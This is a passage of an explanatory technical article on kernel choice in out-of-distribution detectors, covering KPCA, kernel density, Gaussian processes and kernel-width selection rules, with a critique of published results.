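# Learning the kernel in kernel-based out-of-distribution detectors

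## What a kernel does in out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine learning model's training data. A classifier trained to name dishes in photographs will also label a selfie as a dish, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is a separate check meant to catch the selfie before anyone relies on that label. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and dates the term to 2017.

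Many out-of-distribution detectors use a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The detector uses the kernel to compare a new input with the training data and flags the input when the similarity is low. The results depend heavily on which inputs count as similar, which researchers usually decide by hand or by a rule of thumb. In principle, an optimiser could decide this instead, but researchers disagree about whether it would do better.

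### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the model's training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. What counts as a different distribution depends on the application. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes absent from training, from covariate shift, where the classes are the same but the inputs look different, such as sketches instead of photographs. Most research focuses on detecting semantic shift, because a good classifier should still recognise a dog in a sketch. They also give a looser definition, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot or should not generalise to it. Under this definition, a cautious medical classifier might reject a scan from an unfamiliar machine even though the disease is familiar. OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data are called "near" OOD,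 and the rest are called "far" OOD.

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold s. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024), a score above s means ID and a score below it means OOD. Other papers, such as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), reverse the sign, so a high score means OOD. Below, a higher S always means a more familiar input, and quantities that grow with unfamiliarity get a minus sign.

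Two numbers summarise how well a score works. For FPR95, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and then counts the share of OOD inputs that pass too:

FPR95 = Pr(S(x) ≥ s₉₅ | x is OOD), where Pr(S(x) ≥ s₉₅ | x is ID) = 0.95.

Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%. Papers define the metric differently, so their figures are not always interchangeable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the definition above but notes that some studies fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and report how many ID inputs the detector rejects at that setting.

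The other number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, with half credit for ties. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) gives the same interpretation with the score's sign reversed, and puts a perfect detector at 100% and an uninformative one at 50%.

FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how the score ranks inputs. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm moves the threshold along with the scores, so neither measure changes. Changing the kernel therefore matters for detection only if it changes the ranking.

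### Kernels and the features beneath them

Formally, a kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals an inner product in some feature space:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

The map φ sends each input to a vector, which may have infinitely many coordinates. Kernels are useful in practice because k is often quick to compute even when φ is impossible to write down, so a linear method in the feature space becomes a non-linear method on the original inputs.

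Modern detectors usually apply the kernel to a classifier's penultimate features, the vector z computed just before the last linear layer, rather than to raw pixels. The network has discarded much of the information irrelevant to the class by that point, so two photographs of dogs can have similar features even if their pixels have little in common.

Two kernels recur throughout the literature. The cosine kernel is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors:

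k(z, z′) = zᵀz′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).

It ignores the length of the vectors entirely. Its feature map is simply division by the length, φ(z) = z/‖z‖, which places every input on a sphere of radius one. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel, depends on distance:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²).

The kernel equals 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows. The width parameter γ sets how fast it falls. Many authors write γ = 1/(2ℓ²), where ℓ is the lengthscale and has the same units as the distance. The kernel is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale and 0.011 at three. A large γ means a short lengthscale, so only close neighbours count as similar.

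The 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues normalises the features first and then applies the Gaussian kernel. On the unit sphere, the squared distance between two vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so the combined kernel is exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also gives this form. Squared distances on the sphere cannot exceed 4, which makes a given γ easier to interpret than on raw features of arbitrary size.

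### Scores built from a kernel

The simplest kernel score is the kernel density, the average similarity between the new input and the n training points:

S(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

*A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) uses kernel density estimation in exactly this form, usually with a Gaussian kernel. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) applies it inside a neural network, estimating a density with its own kernel width for each channel of each chosen layer, and adds up the results with weights from a logistic regression. Density estimation scales poorly with dimension because the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains.

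A detector may not need the whole density. It needs one boundary, and some statisticians have argued that estimating the density everywhere means solving a harder problem on the way to an easier one. The one-class support vector machine goes for the boundary directly. In the kernel's feature space it looks for a hyperplane that separates the training data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, and its score is

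S(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ.

The optimiser chooses the non-negative weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The parameter ν caps the share of training points that may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes that, for the Gaussian kernel, this method is equivalent to support vector data description, which encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere in feature space. Training leaves the kernel as the user set it.

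Kernel principal component analysis (KPCA) describes the training data by a subspace. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the data vary most; KPCA does this to the mapped vectors φ(x). The detector projects a new input onto the leading q directions and measures what the projection misses, the reconstruction error:

S(x) = −‖(I − U_q U_qᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)‖.

Here μ is the mean of the mapped training data and the columns of U_q are the q directions. ID inputs should lie near the subspace, so projecting them onto it should lose little. If q is zero, only the distance to the mean remains, and for a Gaussian kernel that distance ranks inputs exactly as the kernel density does.

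A Gaussian process (GP) enters from another side, as a method of prediction. It is a probability distribution over functions whose covariance is a kernel, and after seeing training data it returns both a prediction and a variance. For regression with noise variance σ² the predictive variance of the underlying function gives the score

S(x) = −[k(x,x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x],

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points and k_x those between x and each training point. The first term is the uncertainty before any data. The second is the part that the data remove. Far from the training set every entry of k_x tends to zero under a Gaussian kernel, so nothing gets removed and the variance returns to its maximum. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) calls GPs "distance-aware" for this reason and adds that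 the choice of kernel governs the behaviour.

The variance formula does not contain the training targets, the values that the GP is supposed to predict. The targets can influence the score only if the kernel's parameters or σ² are fitted to them. This fitting usually maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the targets after averaging over all the functions that the GP allows.

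Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole batches:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

with x and x′ drawn independently from the training distribution and y and y′ from the distribution behind the new batch. It is the squared distance between the two means in feature space. A large value suggests that the batch as a whole comes from somewhere else, though it does not identify the foreign inputs. With a batch of a single input and a Gaussian kernel the formula shrinks to a constant minus twice the kernel density.

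These scores are all geometric quantities in the kernel's feature space. Kernel density projects φ(x) onto the average of the training vectors, and the one-class machine projects it onto a weighted average. KPCA measures the distance from φ(x) to a subspace, and the GP variance, when σ² is zero, is the squared distance from φ(x) to the span of all the training vectors. Changing the kernel changes the space and the distances in it, so every score may change.

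The cost of computing them exactly is often prohibitive. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images, so its full kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries. Two approximations replace the kernel with an explicit vector of manageable length. Random Fourier features (RFF) use cosines of random projections:

φ(z) = √(2/M) [cos(ω₁ᵀz + u₁), …, cos(ω_Mᵀz + u_M)].

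For the Gaussian kernel, the frequencies ωᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance 2γI, and the phases uᵢ come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. (Fang and colleagues give the covariance as √(2γ), which is actually the standard deviation.) The inner product of two of the resulting feature vectors approximates the kernel more closely as M grows. Since γ only rescales the frequencies, an optimiser can adjust it by gradient descent without drawing new frequencies.

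The Nyström method builds its vector from the kernel values between the input and a small set of training points, the landmarks. With K̃ = ŨΛ̃Ũᵀ as the kernel matrix of M landmarks z̃ᵢ, the vector is

φ(z) = Λ̃^(−1/2) Ũᵀ [k(z, z̃₁), …, k(z, z̃_M)]ᵀ.

RFF doesn't account for where the data lie, while the Nyström method depends on which landmarks the user picks. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the 2024 paper, uses 4,096 random features or 2,048 landmarks for ImageNet-1K.

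### What there is to learn

"Learning the kernel" can mean different things. The simplest is fitting the kernel's width, either as a single γ or as one lengthscale per feature, which lets the kernel discount features that carry little information. Because this fits so few parameters, it can improve or harm the detector only to a limited extent.

A larger step is to learn the kernel's form. The Gaussian kernel depends on the straight-line distance between feature vectors. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖₁), adds up absolute differences coordinate by coordinate, and a polynomial kernel, (zᵀz′ + c)ᵈ, uses the inner product and does not preserve either distance. Putting the cosine kernel underneath another kernel is also a choice of form. An optimiser can search over such choices by fitting the weights in a weighted sum of several kernels. This technique is called multiple kernel learning,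 and it has variants for the one-class support vector machine.

Finally, the features can change. The kernel becomes k(h(x), h(x′)), where h is a neural network, and fitting adjusts the network's weights, perhaps millions of them, together with γ. When a GP uses this kernel, the method is called deep kernel learning (DKL). Learning the features is attractive because detection can depend heavily on them. Fang and colleagues (2025) cut one KPCA detector's average FPR95 from 81% to 49% by moving it from the first block of an image classifier to the last.

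Hand-made and learned kernels are not sharply distinct. Penultimate features are learned by training for classification, so a detector that applies a hand-set Gaussian kernel to them already relies on a learned h. It remains open whether further training aimed at the kernel itself improves on this kind of detector.

Unlike fitting a width, learning the features also risks feature collapse, in which h maps an OOD input to the same point as an ID input. A Gaussian kernel then gives the pair a similarity of 1 at every value of γ. Changing the kernel's form can't separate them either, because any kernel applied on top of h receives the same features for both inputs.

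### How the width changes the ranking

A simple example shows the effect of γ. Two training points lie on a line at 0 and 4. One new input lies at 2, midway between them, and another at 4.5, just outside the right-hand point. Each new input's score is the sum of its Gaussian kernel values with the two training points, where the value at distance d is exp(−γd²). Dividing this sum by two would give the kernel density.

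| γ | Lengthscale ℓ | Score at 2 (gap) | Score at 4.5 (just outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.037 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.071 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At γ = 0.05 the lengthscale is nearly as long as the gap. The point at 2 gets 0.82 from each training point, while the point at 4.5 gets 0.99 from one and only 0.36 from the other, so the point in the gap looks more familiar. At γ = 1 the order reverses, because both training points are now too far from 2 to contribute much. The ranking depends on γ, switching near 0.18, and adjusting the threshold cannot change it.

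The two training points are not enough to determine which ranking is right. If they are samples from one broad population, an input at 2 is ordinary and one at 4.5 is closer to the edge. If they come from two tight clusters, such as two species of bird, the input at 2 is the stranger one. Anyone who chooses γ is assuming one or the other, knowingly or not.

The score becomes uninformative when γ is very small or very large. As γ approaches zero, the score ranks inputs by their distance from the mean of the data, so the input it ranks as most familiar is 2, where there is no training point. At γ = 100, the exact scores still differ, but single-precision arithmetic rounds the score to zero for any input more than about one unit from both training points, so inputs at 2 and 200 receive the same score. Fang and colleagues describe related limits for KPCA in the 2025 version. They report that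 with a very large γ the mapped points are all nearly perpendicular to one another and principal components lose their meaning, while with a very small γ the errors approach those of ordinary principal component analysis.

The ranking depends on the score as well as the width. With σ² = 0, GP variance ranks 4.5 as the more familiar point even at γ = 0.05, with a variance of 0.017 against 0.075 in the gap. Raising σ² to 1 makes the gap the more familiar point again, with a variance of 0.45 against 0.50 at 4.5. A width that suits one detector may therefore be wrong for another, and for a GP the noise level should be chosen too.

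In real data, the right width may vary from place to place, which an example with two points cannot show. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* illustrates this with 1,000 noisy points scattered along a large crescent and a small one. Kernel density with a single width tends to underfit these data because the same width has to fit both crescents. Tuning γ more carefully would not fix this, which is an argument for learning more than the width.

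Papers choose the kernel width in different ways. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for models that predict the properties of materials, sets the width of its kernel density estimate by Scott's rule, a textbook formula based on the number of data points and dimensions. For KPCA, it fixes γ at 2 and keeps 50 components. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tunes the KPCA width along with the number of landmarks and components. Scott's rule is meant to give an accurate density estimate, which is a different goal from ranking ID inputs above OOD inputs.

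### The question as posed in 2024

Fang and colleagues presented their KPCA detector at NeurIPS 2024. They chose its two kernels, the cosine and the cosine-Gaussian, by analysing why an existing nearest-neighbour detector worked. In the conclusion, they list as a limitation that the kernels were "still manually selected with carefully-tuned parameters", and ask whether the parameters could be learned from data "according to some optimization objective". They name DKL, with an additional learning step on the features, as a candidate, but do not specify the objective.

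## The case for choosing the kernel by hand

An OOD detector is usually added to a classifier that has already been trained and tested. Learning a kernel requires another round of training, and the objective chosen for it may have little to do with detection. Choosing a kernel by hand means finding out how the features of unfamiliar inputs differ from those of familiar ones, building that difference into the kernel and tuning a width. This leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas methods that alter features can make it less accurate. Fang and colleagues cite a result in which removing the top 10% of feature values lowered an image classifier's accuracy on ID data by nearly 1.3%.

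Fang and colleagues' own KPCA detector only reads the features. It is also a good test of choosing the kernel by hand, because they give a reason for each part and test the effect of removing most of the parts in turn. The 2024 paper introduced the detector with RFF. The extended version, published in an IEEE journal in 2026, adds the Nyström approximation and a fuller account of why the kernel works.

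### From nearest neighbours to a kernel

The design began with a nearest-neighbour detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2022. It divides each feature vector by its length and scores a new input by its distance to the closest training feature:

S(x) = −minᵢ ‖ z/‖z‖ − zᵢ/‖zᵢ‖ ‖.

Without the division by length, this detector does notably worse. Fang and colleagues drew two lessons for a kernel. It should ignore the length of the features, which the cosine kernel does, and it should use the distance between the normalised features, which a Gaussian kernel on top does. The full procedure has four steps:

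1. Run the ID training images through the trained classifier and divide each penultimate feature vector by its length.
2. Apply the Gaussian kernel to the normalised vectors through RFF or Nyström.
3. Run PCA on the mapped vectors and keep the leading q directions, where q is the smallest number that reaches a chosen share of the variance.
4. Map each new input in the same way and score it by minus its reconstruction error.

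The first three steps run once, and none of them involves gradient descent. The error in step 4 equals the length of the projection onto the discarded directions, so the detector measures how far an input deviates along directions in which the training data hardly vary. The Nyström version works well only when the kept directions account for over 99% of the variance, so the score comes from directions that hold less than 1% of it. The RFF version works better when the kept directions account for a smaller share.

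### Why unequal feature lengths spoil plain PCA

Without a kernel, the detector barely works. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, plain PCA has an average FPR95 of 84.41%. Its AUROC is about 45% on two of the four OOD test sets, the scene-photograph collections SUN and Places. This is worse than guessing, so the detector tends to score the scenes as more in-distribution than ImageNet's own test images.

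Fang and colleagues trace the failure to feature length, which differs between ID and OOD inputs. PCA subtracts the mean of the ID training features from every input's features, because the OOD mean is unknown. If OOD features have a different typical length, they end up off-centre, which Fang and colleagues argue makes their projections misleading. The researchers plot features from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against features from two sets of scenes. Normalising the features brings the ID and OOD means much closer together, and the ID and OOD reconstruction errors separate.

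Being off-centre can help an OOD input pass, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose that the training features vary mainly along the first axis, their mean lies on it, and PCA keeps that axis. An ID feature at (10, 1) is 6 degrees off the axis and 1 unit from it. An OOD feature at (2, 0.8) is 22 degrees off the axis but only 0.8 units from it, because the feature is short. Plain PCA therefore ranks the OOD feature as more typical of the training data than the ID feature.

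One remedy is to divide the error by the feature's length, which gives 0.10 for the ID feature and 0.37 for the OOD feature, the correct order. Fang and colleagues attribute this remedy to *Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection* (Guan, 2023). The cosine kernel instead normalises the features before PCA, so the subspace describes directions. The two methods perform similarly. When Fang and colleagues multiplied each error score by the same confidence score from the classifier, dividing by length after PCA gave an FPR95 of 49.50% and the cosine kernel gave 47.02%. When they used a different score as the multiplier, dividing after PCA did better, with 18.66% against 19.73% for the cosine kernel.

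### What the Gaussian kernel adds

The argument for the Gaussian kernel is less rigorous. The stated reason for choosing it is that it preserves the Euclidean distances that work so well in the nearest-neighbour detector, whereas the polynomial kernel uses inner products. But on the unit sphere the inner product determines the distance, so this contrast disappears. A polynomial kernel with c ≥ 1 also decreases there as the distance grows, and even the cosine kernel alone preserves every distance.

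The kernels differ in how fast similarity falls. A Gaussian kernel with a fairly large γ treats only close neighbours as similar, which lets the principal components follow a curved cloud of features. With the cosine kernel, the components describe a flat subspace. Whether the extra flexibility helps has to be tested, and the case for this kernel rests mostly on the ablation that swaps one kernel for another.

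The ablation uses ImageNet-1K as ID data, ResNet50 as the classifier and four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN, Places and Textures. The figures are percentages averaged over the four sets.

| Kernel | Approximation | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PCA) | none | 84.41 | 57.46 |
| Cosine | none | 58.40 | 83.86 |
| Cosine-polynomial | random | 68.01 | 77.95 |
| Cosine-polynomial | Nyström | 58.42 | 83.79 |
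| Cosine-Laplacian | random | 62.54 | 80.60 |
| Cosine-Laplacian | Nyström | 54.05 | 86.71 |
| Cosine-Gaussian | random | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Cosine-Gaussian | Nyström | 38.15 | 91.02 |
| Gaussian alone | random | 94.88 | 50.60 |
| Gaussian alone | Nyström | 38.15 | 35.44 |

Normalisation alone lowers FPR95 by 26 points. The Gaussian kernel lowers it by another 10 points with RFF and 20 with Nyström. The polynomial kernel never improves on the cosine kernel. The Laplacian kernel does by about four points with Nyström, although Fang and colleagues write that it doesn't.

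The last row cannot be right. At the FPR95 threshold, 95% of ID inputs score above the line and a share 1 − FPR95 of OOD inputs score below it. Any pair made of one such ID input and one such OOD input is in the correct order, so

AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − FPR95).

An FPR95 of 38.15% implies an AUROC of at least 59%, but the paper reports 35.44%. The AUROC is also too low for the FPR95 on each of the four OOD sets, so the error is not confined to the average. The average FPR95 matches the cosine-Gaussian row to the second decimal, although the figures for the separate sets differ. At least one of the two columns must contain errors, so the row is not evidence for or against normalisation.

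The result in the row above it is possible but hard to interpret. The authors conclude from it that the Gaussian kernel needs the cosine kernel underneath. But any Gaussian kernel also gives an FPR95 near 95% and an AUROC near 50% when γ is far too large. Raw features can be much farther apart than normalised ones, so a γ that suits normalised features may be far too large for raw ones. The authors do not report whether they tuned γ separately for each kernel. The drop from plain PCA to the cosine kernel is better evidence for normalisation, because neither method uses γ.

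None of the figures has an error bar. Fang and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper's checklist that the networks are pre-trained and PCA is deterministic. But RFF draws its frequencies at random, so another draw would change the 48.60% by an unknown amount. That matters little for gaps of 10 or 20 points but could matter for a gap of two.

### Choosing landmarks by confidence

The Nyström version compares each input with 2,048 training images, and somebody has to decide which ones. Fang and colleagues take those on which the classifier is least confident. They measure confidence by

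E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

where f_c(x) is the classifier's raw output for class c, called a logit, and T is a constant. E is large when one class has a very high logit. The authors call E the energy and describe their landmarks as "low-energy". In the usual definition, which Guan gives, the energy has a minus sign, and the same images would have high energy. "Low-confidence" avoids the confusion.

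In the paper's argument, a threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs must be high enough to accept some that the subspace reconstructs badly. These tend to lie at the sparse edge of the data, where a uniform sample places few landmarks. That threshold also admits every OOD input with a similar error. Placing more landmarks at the edge should reduce the errors there and allow a lower threshold. The paper states this as a formal proposition but supports it with a sketch rather than a proof.

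The results are easiest to read next to those of the other versions. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine kernel only | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 |
| Nyström, high-confidence landmarks | 67.04 | 75.47 | 82.43 | 7.98 | 58.23 |
| Nyström, uniform landmarks | 52.28 | 61.50 | 73.59 | 12.38 | 49.94 |
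| RFF | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 |
| Nyström, low-confidence landmarks | 38.61 | 43.47 | 57.35 | 13.16 | 38.15 |

With high-confidence landmarks, the detector performs almost exactly like the cosine kernel alone, so the Gaussian kernel adds almost nothing. Uniform landmarks improve on the cosine kernel by 8 points, but they only do about as well as RFF. The Nyström method's advantage over RFF therefore comes entirely from picking low-confidence images, which adds another 12 points. The paper credits this advantage to the method's use of the data, but a uniform sample of the data does no better than random frequencies. Textures are an exception, because detection there is already good with normalisation alone and gets slightly worse with the Gaussian kernel.

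With so few landmarks, the inner products of the Nyström vectors may not match the Gaussian kernel closely, especially far from the landmarks. Fang and colleagues accept this and write that accurate approximation is no longer their main concern. The landmarks are therefore part of the kernel's design. They add information that γ does not contain, namely where the classifier is unsure, without requiring OOD data or extra training. To justify learning the kernel, a learned kernel has to outperform this hand-made one, not just a Gaussian kernel with a default width.

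### Cost and results against nearest-neighbour search

The nearest-neighbour detector must store the features of every ImageNet-1K training image and search them for each new input. On the test machine, this takes about 20 GiB of memory and 15.59 milliseconds per input. The KPCA detector stores only its map, mean and projection matrix. In the extended paper, the RFF version needs 93 MiB and 0.464 milliseconds, and the Nyström version needs 83 MiB and 0.212 milliseconds. The 2024 paper reports lower figures for the RFF version, 29 MiB and 0.086 milliseconds, with the same number of random features. Neither paper explains the difference. Even at 0.464 milliseconds, the RFF version is more than 30 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search. All these times exclude running the classifier.

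KPCA needs less computation than nearest-neighbour search and is also more accurate in these tests. On the standard ResNet50, nearest-neighbour search has an average FPR95 of 53.97%, against 48.60% for KPCA with RFF and 38.15% with Nyström. On a ResNet50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the figures are 38.47%, 32.11% and 20.09%. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, they are 30.77%, 27.34% and 25.73%. The same kernel form works for two datasets and two ways of training, which supports designing it from properties of the features.

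Because the detector doesn't change the classifier, users can also combine it with other methods. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large feature values before computing a confidence score, and reaches 31.43% on ResNet50 by itself. Multiplying its score by the KPCA score lowers this to 17.68% with RFF and 15.26% with Nyström, the lowest average in the paper's comparison with other clipping methods.

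Another comparison, from 2024, doesn't show how well exact KPCA would have detected OOD inputs. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, Fang and colleagues found that their explicit maps did better than KPCA computed from the full kernel matrix. But their kernel-matrix formula multiplies the kernel values by the discarded eigenvectors without dividing by the square root of each eigenvalue, so it does not compute the reconstruction error.

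### Normalisation without a Gaussian kernel

If feature length is the main obstacle, normalisation should help detectors of other kinds too. Müller and Hein tested this in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, after rescaling by the covariance of the training features:

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Mahalanobis++ applies the same formula to normalised features. It has no Gaussian kernel and no γ. It fits the means and the covariance to the ID data by direct calculation, without an optimiser.

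Fang and colleagues compare both versions on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. Normalisation lowers the average FPR95 from 43.21% to 40.28% and raises the AUROC from 90.69% to 91.28%. This gain is modest, much smaller than the 26 points that normalisation brought to plain PCA on ResNet50. The Mahalanobis detector already rescales the features, so normalisation may have less to correct. The ResNet50 figures in the same paper, 87.43% and 45.02%, differ far more, but the difference cannot be credited to normalisation because the first comes from a model with standard training and the second from one with regularised training.

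The hand-made Gaussian kernel also has its weakest results on ViT. KPCA has an FPR95 of 51.25% with RFF and 41.92% with Nyström, and Mahalanobis++ beats both. So does the classifier's largest logit, at 39.93%, even though it needs no training features. Combining the two KPCA versions gives an FPR95 of 32.20%, the lowest in that comparison, but an AUROC of only 88.59%, below that of Mahalanobis++. On the regularised ResNet50 models the ranking is reversed, with an FPR95 of 20.09% for KPCA with Nyström and 45.02% for Mahalanobis++. A kernel designed around the features of one family of networks may thus need redesigning for another.

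### How the width gets its value

The main parameter left for light tuning is γ. Both papers report that detection fails when γ is very large or very small, and that good values lie in between. The Nyström version, which has the best results, is significantly more sensitive to γ than the RFF version. Fang and colleagues suggest that a map built on a few selected landmarks needs a more precisely set kernel.

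The papers do not make clear how γ was chosen. In 2024, Fang and colleagues advised tuning it carefully for each ID dataset, but neither paper gives the value used for the main results, a rule for finding it or a validation set. The curves showing the effect of γ plot FPR95 and AUROC averaged over the benchmark's own OOD sets, which also supply the final figures. Picking the best γ from those curves would mean tuning on the test data, a problem that extends well beyond this detector. Neither paper reports doing this or rules it out. The 2024 checklist refers to the appendix and the released code for experimental details, but a value of γ in the code would not show which data were used to choose it.

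The share of variance that sets q raises the same question, since Fang and colleagues show its effect on the same OOD sets. In the extended paper, they list the tuning as a limitation and offer learned versions of the detector as a partial remedy. Until someone reports results with γ chosen from ID data alone, the 38.15% is best read as what the Nyström version can achieve at a well-chosen width, and a user with no OOD examples may do worse.

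## The case for fitting a few kernel parameters to in-distribution data

Fang and colleagues do not report how they chose γ, so another team cannot repeat the choice on new data. If a rule computes the width from ID data instead, two teams with the same features get the same width, and neither needs OOD examples. These rules also need little compute. Some take a single pass over the data, and even the slow ones refit a small detector a few hundred times, whereas learning the features requires training a network.

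A single kernel width is also hard to overfit, because fitting it doesn't change the features. The width may not need to be exact. In *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017) plotted the error of support vector data description (SVDD) against its kernel width and typically found a range of widths with almost the same error.

The difficulty is deciding what the rule should optimise. Computing FPR95 or AUROC requires OOD inputs, so each rule optimises a substitute, and the substitutes lead to quite different kernel widths.

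### Typical distances

The median heuristic matches the kernel width to the typical distance between training points. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) analyses a version with lengthscale ℓ = √(H/2), where H is the median of the squared distances between all pairs of points, so γ = 1/H. Two points at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.37. Some authors use ℓ = √H, which raises this to 0.61. The width is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.4 when a paper names the heuristic without giving the formula.

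The heuristic avoids extreme widths, which make a kernel score uninformative. A tiny width turns the kernel matrix into the identity matrix, and a huge width turns every entry into 1.

Garreau and colleagues proved that the random error in H shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a fresh sample of the same size gives nearly the same width. That width can still be a poor choice. They compared it with the width that maximises the power of an MMD test, which is its chance of detecting a real difference between two samples. When the two distributions were normal and had very different means, the two widths were almost the same. When only the variance differed, the heuristic's width was too large. They suspect that this happens in many tasks where the distributions are not well separated, which would include near-OOD detection.

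The heuristic is still common. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) calls it "widely adopted", although the paper's own test of whether a model has forgotten some of its training data depends strongly on the width. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) uses a kernel test from particle physics and sets the width at the 90th percentile of the pairwise distances, because earlier work found that this gives fairly even sensitivity to many kinds of anomaly. If the distribution of distances has several peaks, it uses the peak at the shortest distance. The choice matters because a small width favours narrow anomalies and a large one favours broad ones, as *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

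In the example with training points at 0 and 4, the only pairwise distance is 4, so H = 16 and γ = 1/16. This γ is below 0.18, where the ranking switches, so the detector rates the input at 2 as more familiar than the one at 4.5.

### Likelihood with one point left out

Kernel density estimates a probability density, so it seems natural to choose the width that makes the training data most probable. This requires a kernel that integrates to one. In one dimension the density is

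p(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−(x − xⱼ)²/(2ℓ²)) / (ℓ√(2π)).

Maximising the ordinary likelihood, Σᵢ log p(xᵢ), fails because the density at each training point xᵢ includes that point's own kernel, which contributes 1/(nℓ√(2π)). This term grows without limit as the kernel width ℓ shrinks, so the optimiser drives ℓ to zero. The resulting detector would reject everything except exact copies of its training data.

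Leave-one-out likelihood drops each point's own kernel:

L(ℓ) = Σᵢ log [ (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/(2ℓ²)) / (ℓ√(2π)) ].

Each point's density now comes only from the other points. If ℓ is much shorter than the distance to the nearest neighbour, that density is practically zero and L is very low. If ℓ is very long, the density is spread too thinly, which also lowers L. The maximum lies in between, at a width that makes each training point likely given the others. Exact duplicates can still drive the width to zero. If every point appears twice, for example, each point's copy gives it a density that keeps rising as ℓ shrinks.

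With points at 0 and 4, each point has one neighbour at a distance of 4, so

L(ℓ) = 2(−log ℓ − 8/ℓ²) + constant.

The derivative is zero when ℓ² = 16, which gives ℓ = 4 and γ = 1/32. At this width, the input at 2 scores 1.76 and the one at 4.5 scores 1.52, so the input in the gap still has the higher familiarity score.

Two points give hardly any evidence of clusters. If two more training points arrive, at −0.5 and 3.5, the data form two tight pairs, and leave-one-out likelihood selects ℓ = 0.5, or γ = 2. The input at 2 then scores 0.012 and the one at 4.5 scores 0.74, which reverses their ranking. The median heuristic's width only falls from 2.8 to 2.7, because four of the six distances are between the pairs. A person could see the two pairs on a line and set γ to match, but nobody can inspect a feature space with thousands of dimensions this way.

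High dimension is also a problem for the likelihood. With d features, the normalising factor contains ℓᵈ, so the width fitted to the original two points is ℓ = 4/√d. Adding 99 constant features leaves every distance unchanged but shrinks the fitted width from 4 to 0.4, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Penultimate-layer features often vary mostly along a few directions, so a width fitted in the full space may be too small.

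Many users of kernel density estimation set the bandwidth with a textbook formula instead of fitting it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), for instance, uses Silverman's rule, which is similar to Scott's rule.

### Widths for a one-class boundary

SVDD draws a boundary around the training data, so its width criteria mostly concern the shape of that boundary. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, start from the identity matrix. When the kernel matrix is close to it, every training point becomes a support vector, one of the points that define the boundary, and the detector overfits severely. They therefore require the matrix to differ from the identity by a minimum amount, set by a tolerance δ, and derive a width that guarantees this:

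ℓ = √( D̄² / ln((N − 1)/δ²) ).

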